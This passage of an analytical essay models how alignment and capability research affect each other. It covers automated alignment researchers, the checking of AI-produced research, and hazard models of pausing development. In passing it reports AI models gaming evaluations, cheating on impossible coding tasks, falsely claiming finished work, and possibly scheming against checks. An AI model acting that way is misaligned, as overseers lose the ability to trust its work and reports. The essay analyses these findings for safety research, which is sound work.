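where σ is again the elasticity of substitution. With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.61 as before, the limit is about 370 times *L*. Efficiency gains act like population growth for AI researchers. They bring research closer to this limit, but only AI that can do new kinds of task raises it. The limit applies to the amount of research, so even 370 times as much wouldn't shorten a chain of steps that each had to wait for a human decision.

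The supply of AI labour is already growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. They also point out that research output tends to rise less than AI's help with human tasks would suggest, because labour is only part of research. A hundredfold rise in this input could therefore produce a much smaller gain in results and barely shorten the slowest projects.

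*From AGI to ASI* (2026) counters that it would be a strong assumption to expect hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers to have a negligible effect on progress. That seems right, and that many researchers might also find ways to break up tasks that look serial today. But they could share the same blind spots. Trammell notes that copies of one model have highly correlated biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This matters if, as Soares suggests, fields advance when newcomers think differently, because new copies of a model would think much like the existing ones. Trammell does expect that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

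Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how far AI research can run in parallel. He proposes having increasingly large teams of AI agents work for a fixed period on a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. To learn about serial time, researchers would also have to vary how fast each agent runs and include at least one problem that the agents couldn't solve without a new concept.

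## What if each kind of research speeds up the other?

In Model 1, neither the alignment total nor the capability total affects how fast the other grows. But capability research produces the AI systems that help with alignment research, and some alignment results make AI systems more useful. Each total may therefore affect how fast the other grows.

### The coupled model

Let *X* be the alignment total so far and *Y* the capability total so far. A simple coupled version of the model is

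alignment per year = *m*(1 + *gY*)

capability per year = *n*(1 + *hX*).

Today both totals are zero, and *m* and *n* are the current rates. The number *g* measures how much capability speeds up alignment research, and *h* measures how much alignment speeds up capability research. If both are zero, this is Model 1 again. Dividing one rate by the other gives the world ratio at any point:

*R* = (*m*/*n*) × (1 + *gY*)/(1 + *hX*).

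Suppose *m*/*n* is 0.1, the trigger is at 1,000 units of capability, *h* is zero and *g* is 0.002. By the trigger, AI help has made alignment research three times as fast, so *R* has risen from 0.1 to 0.3 and the world has 200 units of alignment instead of 100. A researcher whose year of work yields one unit today would get almost three from a year just before the trigger, so *a* depends on when the work is done.

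The benchmark also depends on when a paper comes out. If a paper with *a* = 2 and *c* = 10 comes out today, the world skips from 0 to 10 units of capability. It would have produced about one unit of alignment over that stretch, so the final total rises from 200 to 201. If the same paper comes out when capability has reached 900, the world skips the stretch from 900 to 910, which would have produced 2.8 units of alignment, so the final total falls by 0.8.

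This differs from the earlier rule that a paper must beat the ratio at the very end. That rule is right if *R* changes because time passes or because other people have got further with their work. But if *R* rises because of capability itself, a paper that advances capability also makes the better tools arrive sooner, so the world loses some of today's less productive research instead of the productive research at the end. The same is true if companies take alignment more seriously because of what their systems can do. Someone who expects a lot of help from AI should therefore be more willing to publish now than the earlier rule suggests, and less willing as the trigger approaches. The difference is smaller if people need years to learn how to use each new system, because those years would still be lost.

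The effect of *h* is less obvious. If *g* is zero and *h* is 0.01, with everything else as before, capability research is 1.7 times as fast by the trigger, and the world reaches the trigger with only 73 units of alignment. A paper with *a* = 2 and no direct effect on capability adds its full two units if it comes out just before the trigger. If it comes out today, it raises the final total by only 1.2, because it speeds up capability research all the way to the trigger. So even a pure alignment paper can have a hidden *c*, which is larger the earlier the paper appears.

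### Better models to study, and to do the studying

Stronger models can help alignment by being better objects of study. A commenter on Soares's argument about serial time gave an example from interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. People can't make sense of the features that a shallow network learns from handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those that a deep network learns from a large collection of photographs. The commenter thought the question was at which level of capability researchers learn the most for the time it takes to get there. It may be worth waiting for the first model with interpretable features, but the tenth may add little.

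AI systems that do the research themselves could have a much larger effect. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems speed up capability research. In the other, people use AI systems safely to get better at handling stronger ones. He worries most about the capability loop taking off while safety work still depends on slow, scarce human labor.

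Carlsmith's main goal is an alignment MVP (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Jan Leike. This is an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that people should aim for this before they try to align a superintelligence. Anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align this weaker system, and people may be able to align only the weaker one. In the ratio model, humans would then have to do only enough alignment research to align the MVP, which would help with the rest if there was still time to use it.

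### Alignment escape velocity

The commenter who thought a craft of alignment might be good enough hoped for "alignment escape velocity", in which each aligned generation of AI helps researchers align the next before anyone builds it.

Suppose the next generation of AI is 12 months away, and aligning it takes 10 months with the current generation's help. Each new generation doubles the speed of alignment research, but aligning its successor takes one and a half times as much work. The time needed falls to 7.5 months, then 5.6. If new generations keep arriving every 12 months, alignment research finishes with more time to spare each time.

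But new systems also speed up capability research. If each generation makes it 1.5 times as fast, the gaps between generations shrink from 12 months to 8 and then to 5.3. The developers align two generations in time and finish the third about nine days late. To stay ahead indefinitely, they need alignment research to speed up each generation by at least the capability speedup multiplied by the growth in the amount of alignment work. With these numbers, capability research can speed up by at most a third per generation. Early successes are weak evidence that this condition holds, because a field that starts with a lead can align several generations before the lead runs out.

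Each generation also has to actually be aligned, not just believed to be by its developers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan in which one generation of agents does the research to align its successor and helps estimate how likely the successor is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, developers have the successor work on the next generation. If each of ten handovers has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%.

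The risk may grow with every change to a system. The Alignment Drift Hypothesis, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, holds that an initially aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers select each modification using fixed but unreliable measures of alignment. The post's author doesn't think this always happens. If it often does, some of the alignment work for each generation goes into repairing what the last round of changes broke, so the amount of work grows faster than it would from the difficulty of the new system alone.

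### Help that comes too late

AI systems might become good at alignment research only when little time is left to use them. Suppose *R* is 0.1 until they do and 0.5 afterwards. If the change comes with 300 units of capability still to go, the world reaches the trigger with 70 + 150 = 220 units of alignment. If only 50 units remain, it reaches the trigger with 95 + 25 = 120, not much more than the 100 it would have had without their help.

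Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts. So there will probably be a period when someone has a system that could do this research and still controls it. He doesn't assume people will use this period well. Alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Automating any kind of task well also takes dedicated effort, and companies may put their staff and computing power elsewhere. He therefore still considers it extremely important to limit the pace of capability research, although when best to pause is a separate question.

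An online critic of the essay was more pessimistic, and denied that safety research has a feedback loop comparable to the one in capability research. The critic saw no reason to think that AI would be as useful for safety as for capability, or that much less safety work than capability work remained. The critic also thought that commercial incentives wouldn't correct this. The critic's first point is partly empirical, and experiments from 2026 bear on it.

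### When alignment helps capability

The 2022 essay on privacy argues that *h* is large. Its author thinks that solving alignment requires a detailed understanding of nearly all the core pieces of intelligence, so any team that could do it would find it very easy to build a powerful AI. If so, the results that help alignment most are also the riskiest to publish.

In the ratio model, a large *c* isn't enough to justify secrecy, because these results also have a large *a*. With *R* at 0.1, a minor insight with *a* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5 adds 0.15 units to the final total, while a deep one with *a* = 4 and *c* = 20 adds 2 units. The deep insight does harm only if its *c* is more than ten times its *a*. If *c* were 60, the total would fall by 2 units.

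The ratio could well change with the last pieces of a theory. The essay author's guesses imply that publishing the last 5% of the insights behind a system does as much for capability as publishing the other 95%. The alignment value may be just as concentrated at the end, which would keep the ratio the same, but nobody in the discussion gave a reason to expect this.

Some participants questioned how much the overlap matters. One thought that alignment is more likely to succeed if powerful AI comes from theory rather than trial and error, even if it comes sooner, because people would understand what they had built. In the model, such theory lowers *A* and adds to *c*. Another pointed out that the theories may overlap more than the practical work, since one team could develop tools for reading a system's thoughts while another designed the system. A result that helps only the first team has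 a small *c*, even if both teams started from the same theory.

Alignment can also help capability without any deep theory, by making products better. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists many areas that advance both, including factual accuracy, following instructions, and giving feedback on each step of a model's reasoning. It encourages capability researchers to consider alignment work, partly because that work can help get products launched. Its leading example is learning from human feedback, though people still dispute how that affects capability. When alignment helps capability in this way, *h* depends on how much money a better-behaved product brings in and what the company spends it on. The same technique could therefore have a much larger *c* at a company that sells its models than at a university.

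### Automated alignment researchers

Experiments by Anthropic and its research fellows give some idea of *g*. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presents an agent that, with little human involvement, trains models to avoid failures such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic then tested whether its Claude models could speed up research on supervising AI systems that are smarter than their supervisors. The Decoder reports that nine copies of Claude did far better than human researchers. But when Anthropic applied the winning method to its production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The copies had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, and Anthropic acknowledged that the task was unusually well suited to automation.

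In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests, and had five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on each for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and share its code and score with the others. The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed. It combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve any one of them. Agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from stronger models, and a method didn't count if it clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

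Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on a method. On all seven failures the humans worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the training chips, while the humans received $150.

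The comparison gave the agents an advantage, however, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which also selects for luck. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human proposals closed 20% on average, but Anthropic says that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Perhaps more importantly, agents did no better when they started from a human's idea, so a lack of human guidance doesn't seem to be what limits them on problems like these.

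One part of the study resembles a single step of alignment escape velocity. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%.

The two models are only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or less than two months of progress at the recent rate, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training. The score came from Petri, which simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and Sonnet 5 had been using Petri results to choose its solutions. Chen and colleagues add that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and that ten failures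 don't cover all of alignment.

Still, the results count against the view that AI will be no use for alignment until the very end, since current models can already do a kind of alignment research cheaply and with little supervision. The results also suggest that alignment progress doesn't all come from understanding intelligence, since most of the methods were variations on published training techniques. But the study checked only that the methods didn't reduce capability, so some of them may have made the models more useful.

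### Does automation raise the world ratio?

AI also speeds up capability research, so a positive *g* isn't enough for AI help to raise *R*. To account for this, we can divide *R* by the speedup in capability research. If AI makes alignment research three times as fast and capability research five times as fast, *R* falls to three-fifths of its former value, even though alignment researchers are getting more done.

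In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated work from internal records, such as Slack messages, on a scale by Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at the "leads" level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. None was fully autonomous.

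These figures measure who does the work, not how much faster it goes. Such ratings also have no standard method, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced. Anthropic's earlier evidence was weaker. METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with problems of sample size and framing, and for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The new index does cover that intermediate stage.

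According to the same release, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July, but about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. Safety therefore got 0.064 units of computing power for every unit used on other research overall, and 0.136 in AI-driven work. If computing power were a fair measure of progress, a shift towards AI-driven research in these proportions would roughly double the company's *R*.

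That is a big assumption. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. The figures also come from a single week at a company that may care more about safety than its competitors. And the advantage would disappear if AI-driven computing, relative to ordinary computing, were a little over twice as productive for capability as for alignment.

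Cheap AI labour might still speed up alignment research more than capability research if capability research is limited mostly by computing power, which alignment theory needs much less of. The main counterargument is that alignment research is harder to check.

### Checking the work

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In the first, they only check whether a number has gone up, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", which for him includes mathematics, they rely on experiments, predictions and proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly think about whether an argument is right, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Capability research has many numbers to raise. Alignment research has some too, but it also includes a good deal of conceptual work.

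Research is easier to automate when its results are easy to check, because developers can train AI directly on those results. All ten failures in the August study had benchmarks, so the study shows what agents can do on the part of alignment that is easiest to measure. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. An agent working on those failures could not try hundreds of ideas at 30 minutes each. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

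The earlier formula for the limits of automation shows how much this could matter. Suppose AI can do only half of the tasks in alignment research, because the work is hard to check, but 90% of those in capability research. With σ at 0.61 and unlimited AI labour, *R* would fall by a factor of about 60. These shares are invented, and no company has unlimited labour, but the part of alignment research that AI can't do would matter far more than how well it does the rest.

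People might also automate the difficult part badly without noticing. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this could lead developers to release a dangerous system even if no AI deliberately sabotages the research. Researchers can't safely give an advanced AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it reveals and how much different pieces of evidence share the same flaws. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people are least likely to spot. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make and that reviewers don't think to look for.

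Current models already make some of these errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the headline results came from cheating. Most of the cases were agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. But those agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the benchmarks made it fairly clear what counted as success.

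If errors go unnoticed, *R* can appear to rise while it is falling. Suppose automation triples the output of alignment research, so that *R* seems to go from 0.1 to 0.3. If three-quarters of the new total is wrong and nobody notices, and earlier research was sound, the true ratio has fallen to 0.075. Capability research has less of this problem because developers soon notice when a model doesn't work and can try again. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay wrote that capability is ultimately tested by measures such as revenue, while only fallible human judgement can assess alignment.

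More human checking would reduce the errors but also slow the work. Human code review is already the bottleneck in ordinary programming at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because capability researchers also need AI to do good work in areas that are hard to check, so companies have a commercial reason to solve the problem. He accepts that their solutions may come late, and that a mistake in capability research usually wastes a training run, while a mistake about safety could be irreversible. His larger hope is to automate experimental alignment research first, then use a great deal of it to find better ways of checking conceptual alignment research. Such methods include having AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge and breaking a judgement into smaller ones.

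Bowkis and colleagues also see these as leading candidates, but they point out that neither has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same flaws. A person could check every piece correctly and still be far too confident in the combined evidence.

Researchers can study part of this disagreement now. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on problems that people can easily check, then testing it on harder ones that they can still check, to learn whether it would do honest work on problems they can't check. The test fails if the AI is scheming, because it could choose to do good work only on problems that people can check.

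## What if danger rises gradually instead of at one threshold?

In Model 1, nothing can go wrong until capability reaches *C*, and then the whole outcome is decided at once. Real AI systems may instead become dangerous gradually. A fairly capable system might have a small chance of causing a disaster in any given month, and a stronger one a larger chance. If so, the outcome depends on how long people live with each system, as well as on how much alignment research they have done by the time the most powerful one arrives.

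*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) replaces the trigger with a continuing danger of this kind. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research here covers alignment research, testing and the study of what happens inside models. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

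### State hazard and step hazard

The hazard at any moment is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard over a period adds up to *H*, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − exp(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of a catastrophe in that year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%.

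In Gan's model, the hazard at any moment is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × exp(−*S*).

*F* is capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and d*F*/d*t* is the speed at which it is rising. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. (Gan's *h* has nothing to do with the *h* of the coupled model.)

The first term, *h*(*F*), is the state hazard, the danger from having a model of a given capability in use. It builds up with every month spent at that level. The second term is the step hazard, the danger from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with every unit of capability gained, however long the gain takes. Gan takes the distinction from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

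Suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month, the step hazard is 0.3 per unit of capability, and there is no safety knowledge yet. If the company raises capability by 0.1 in two months, it adds 0.02 of state hazard and 0.03 of step hazard, for a total of 0.05. If it takes six months, the state hazard triples to 0.06 while the step hazard stays at 0.03, for a total of 0.09. Slowing down makes this stretch more dangerous, so it is worthwhile only if people learn enough about safety in the extra four months.

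What they learn reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion. One more unit of *S* divides all later hazard by about 2.7, and 0.69 units halve it. Alignment progress therefore has a definite unit in this model, unlike in Model 1.

### The single trigger as a special case

Suppose all the danger comes from a single step, at one level of capability, and that its size is *K* before any safety knowledge. The total hazard is then *K* × exp(−*S*), where *S* is the knowledge people have when they take that step, and the probability of catastrophe is

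1 − exp(−*K* × exp(−*S*)).

Only the knowledge the company has at that moment matters, regardless of how quickly it got there. If *K* is 4, raising *S* from 1 to 2 cuts the probability from 77% to 42%, and raising *S* to 3 cuts it to 18%.

The ratio rule still works here, because a paper changes *S* at the dangerous step by *a* − *Rc*. The only difference from Model 1 is that the risk falls smoothly as *S* rises instead of vanishing when *S* reaches *A*. A researcher who doesn't know *A* may expect exactly the same results from both models. This happens if they think the chance that *A* is no larger than *S* is exp(−4 × exp(−*S*)), which makes *A* most likely to be around 1.4.

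So Model 1 is very close to a special case of Gan's model. They imply different strategies once there is state hazard, because the passage of time then adds risk.

### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose the company stops developing for a month, then carries on exactly as it would have done. During the month it gains *m* units of safety knowledge. If *H* is the hazard still ahead, this knowledge removes about *mH* of it. But the current model stays in use for an extra month, and its state hazard, after allowing for what people already know, is *w*. The value of the month, measured in hazard saved, is therefore

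*mH* − *w*.

Delay helps if the knowledge gained, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, is greater than the hazard of waiting.

Gan bases the numbers on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Its scenario starts with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which is a total hazard of 1.386. Gan assumes that three-quarters of this hazard comes in the second half of the capability scale, which the company crosses in the last three months, and that state and step hazard contribute equally.

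The value of *m* comes from another of the group's judgments, that outside risk assessors and government limits could together cut the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treats this system as a 12-month pause at the start, and finds that it lowers the chance to 40% if each month of safety research at the usual level adds 0.086 units of knowledge. A year of research then leaves 36% of the later hazard, or 0.493. Waiting adds a hazard of 0.018, and the total of 0.511 gives a 40% chance of catastrophe.

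The following values come from Gan's formulas, with safety research at its usual level.

| Month | Hazard still ahead | Hazard removed by a month's research | Hazard of waiting a month | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

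One month of delay at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. Later delays help less, and from month 15.9 a delay raises the chance of catastrophe. By then the current model is already dangerous, and there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. In the ratio model, by contrast, an extra month before the trigger never does harm, because other people always use it to add to the alignment total.

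Gan chose *m* to match a judgment that a year's pause would help a great deal, so the result that delay helps at the start largely reflects that choice. The calculation is more informative about how the value of delay changes over time.

### How state hazard changes the benchmark

We can use the value of a month to judge a paper. Suppose a paper adds *a* units of safety knowledge and brings the rest of development forward by a small fraction of a month, Δ*t*. The knowledge removes *aH* of hazard, while each month lost would have been worth *mH* − *w*. The paper therefore helps if

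*a*/Δ*t* > *m* − *w*/*H*.

With no state hazard, *w* is zero and the benchmark is *m*, the rate at which everyone else produces safety knowledge. This rate is the world ratio with capability measured in months. State hazard lowers the benchmark, because time that people spend with a dangerous model is worth less. In Gan's scenario, the benchmark falls from 0.084 at the start to 0.072 at month 12 and 0.037 at month 15, although *m* stays at 0.086 throughout.

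A paper that adds 0.005 units of knowledge and brings development forward by a tenth of a month, or about three days, has a ratio of 0.05, so it does harm if published at the start or in month 12 but helps if published in month 15. After month 15.9 the benchmark is negative, and even a paper with no safety content would lower the risk by getting the company through the dangerous period sooner.

Acting on that last result would be rash because it depends on several assumptions, including an even split between state and step hazard. If all the hazard came from steps, waiting would add no risk, so delay would always help. If it all came from having models in use, the turning point would come about a month earlier.

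Another is that the danger ends in month 18. Gan's reason is that an AI at that level, if people still control it, could help align its successors. Suppose instead that the last model's state hazard continued, falling gradually as safety research progressed. Gan's formulas then imply that a month of delay helps at any point in the 18 months. People would have to live with the most dangerous model anyway, and the delay would give them a month to learn with a less dangerous one first.

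How long delay helps also depends on how the company uses its computing power during the pause. If it moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety research, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and delay helps until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, it learns half as fast, and delay helps only until month 14.8.

The overall probability of catastrophe doesn't affect the date of the turning point. If it were 25% instead of 75%, the hazard still ahead and the hazard of waiting would both shrink to about a fifth of their size. A month at the start would be worth only 0.024, but the value of a month would still turn negative at month 15.9.

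### Pauses and slowdowns

So far we have assumed that the company resumes development at its old pace after a pause. But computing power in the scenario doubles every six months, even during a pause. If the company then again uses half of its computing power for capability research, it moves faster than before and spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models.

A pause can therefore help even if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The extra year with a weak model adds 0.028 of hazard, but the faster passage through the later levels removes 0.201. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

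A steady slowdown is worse. Gan considers a rule that cuts capability research from 50% of the company's computing power to 7.7%, which lengthens development from 18 months to 30. The company then spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones, so if safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to about 80%. In the ratio model, neither policy would make a difference in that case, because the alignment total is zero either way.

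The benefit of catching up quickly depends on step hazard being the same at any speed. Gan divides risk into a part that builds up with time and a part that builds up with progress, an approach he takes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026) by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. He also cites their paper for the warning that a fast catch-up could add risk if danger rises more than proportionally with speed. This seems plausible, since people who develop models faster have less time to notice problems.

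Suppose state hazard is *h* per month, development at speed *v* adds a hazard of *kv*² per month, and people learn nothing on the way. Each unit of capability takes 1/*v* months, so the total hazard per unit is *h*/*v* + *kv*. The first term falls with speed and the second rises, and the total is lowest when the speed is √(*h*/*k*). This safest speed rises as *h* grows relative to *k*. A company already moving faster than the safest speed would increase the total hazard by speeding up, even late in the scenario.

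### Does early knowledge protect later models?

In Gan's main scenario, anything people learn from today's models protects them equally well from much stronger ones. This assumption strongly favours early research. If the knowledge becomes less useful as models change, or if better models make safety research more productive, there may be a case for doing the research later.

To test this, Gan lets knowledge lose value as capability rises. In one version, half of what people know at the start still works at the end. He also tries a version in which a month of safety research produces three times as much knowledge at the end as at the start. In each case the company pauses once for 12 months, moves its capability research budget into safety during the pause, and then follows its original path a year late. He adjusts the hazards so that the chance of catastrophe without a pause is always 75%.

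| Research productivity at the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

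Waiting has a clear advantage only when knowledge fades and research also becomes more productive over time. A later pause then produces more knowledge, and less of it fades before the dangerous models arrive. Starting at the best time still improves on an immediate pause by only about three points. With half the knowledge lost and productivity unchanged, the improvement is just 0.03 points. Knowledge loss therefore affects how much a pause achieves more than it affects when to pause.

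Fading also reduces the value of a single early result. If half of the result survives to the end, an extra unit of knowledge at the start removes only about 64% as much hazard as it would without fading. But other people's work from the same month fades too, so the benchmark falls only slightly, from 0.084 to about 0.083. A paper's ratio needs correcting mainly when its results fade faster or slower than those of the research it displaces.

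This is a milder version of the sharp left turn, because knowledge loses value gradually. If it lost value all at once, before most of the danger arose, pausing beforehand would achieve very little, and the company would have to learn afterwards, while it had a much more dangerous model.

### A limit on danger brings back a threshold

Gan developed the model to study two promises a regulator might make. One is a ceiling on the monthly hazard. The other is a deadline that allows no level of capability to arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might then catch up. In the scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month. Without any safety knowledge, the last model's state hazard would be 2.82, about 57 times the ceiling. The company needs at least ln 57, or 4.05, units of knowledge to bring that hazard below the ceiling.

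The danger still rises gradually, but anyone who promises to keep it below a fixed level needs a definite amount of knowledge, much like *A* in Model 1, by a definite time. If the company finishes with 3.9 units, it breaks the promise, although the danger is only slightly greater than with 4.05.

Even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, 20 times as much as usual, it would learn only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. At that rate, 0.236 units a month, it would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company can't keep both promises under any policy.

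That is only a minimum, since the company also has to develop the AI. Gan's practical proposal is to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then follow the original 18-month path. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, capability research needs one-eighth of it instead of half, and safety research can have the rest. The company can then keep both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% if the company goes at full speed and productivity is as assumed. The main drawback is that customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

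A regulator who could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed would have an option that loses much less value. The company could learn for 7.5 months and keep serving customers during development, and the loss would be only 4.1% of the five-year value. Better evidence about how much safety research achieves would therefore be valuable even if it didn't make the research more productive.

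A ceiling alone can increase the total danger. Suppose safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, and the hazards are again adjusted to give a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. A company that slows down to obey the ceiling then falls 52 months behind, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 95%. The monthly hazard is lower, but it continues for so many more months that the total is higher.

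### How much the numbers can support

Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used the AI model Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all the output. The general results follow from the equations, but the figures depend on unmeasured inputs. Gan says that the AI Futures Project's numbers are judgments rather than estimates, and that no one has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

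*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper on agreements between countries, treats the 75% chance of catastrophe as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25%. It cites surveys of AI researchers with even lower medians of 5% to 10%, although those surveys don't refer to the same 18 months.

The timing results are also sensitive to how long development takes. If the full-speed path lasts 36 months and half of all early knowledge fades, the best time for a pause moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3. These months are not forecasts. The direction of the argument is more robust, because the case for delay must weaken as the current model becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains, unless safety research improves enough to compensate.

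The model also keeps some of Model 1's simplifications. Safety knowledge is still a single stock, with no separate bottlenecks. There is only one company, so there is no race. In the main scenario, capability doesn't speed up safety research, although it does in the coupled model.

### Danger from other sources

In Gan's model, everyone would be safe if nobody built the AI. But waiting exposes people to dangers that an aligned AI might remove, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a simple model by Binder (2021) in which people choose when to launch a superintelligence. A successful launch ends the background danger, and a failed one is fatal. They should wait as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of success is larger than the yearly risk from the background danger.

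Suppose the background chance of extinction is μ a year, and the chance that a launch fails falls at a rate of *g* a year. The best time to launch is when that chance reaches

μ/(μ + *g*).

If the background danger μ is 0.1% a year and *g* is 10%, this is about 1%. If μ is 1% a year, it is about 9%. Someone who thinks the world is already very dangerous should therefore accept a much riskier AI.

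Binder's model uses the same logic as Gan's value of a month, since people in both compare how much safer the future becomes with the danger they face while they wait. In Gan's model, that danger comes from the current AI, while in Binder's it comes from everything except the AI. Only Binder's model keeps this danger constant as AI improves and the launch approaches.

Aschenbrenner made a related argument about economic growth in a 2020 paper, which Bostrom also summarises. People may be living in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy them but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the chance of long-term survival, even if it raises the risk for a while. By the same reasoning, a capability paper could have a benefit that neither *a* nor *c* in the ratio model includes, if the AI it helps create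 would remove some other danger.

Bostrom's analysis considers only the interests of people alive today, so the background danger is death from ordinary causes. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have about 1,400 with it, because medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. On these figures, launching superintelligence immediately would lengthen the average life unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

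That compares launching now with never launching. If safety research can lower the risk, it may be better to wait. If the risk again falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's life expectancies imply launching when it reaches about 19%, compared with 1% in the example where only extinction mattered. In most of his own cases, the best delay is less than ten years. It is shortest when safety progress is either very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

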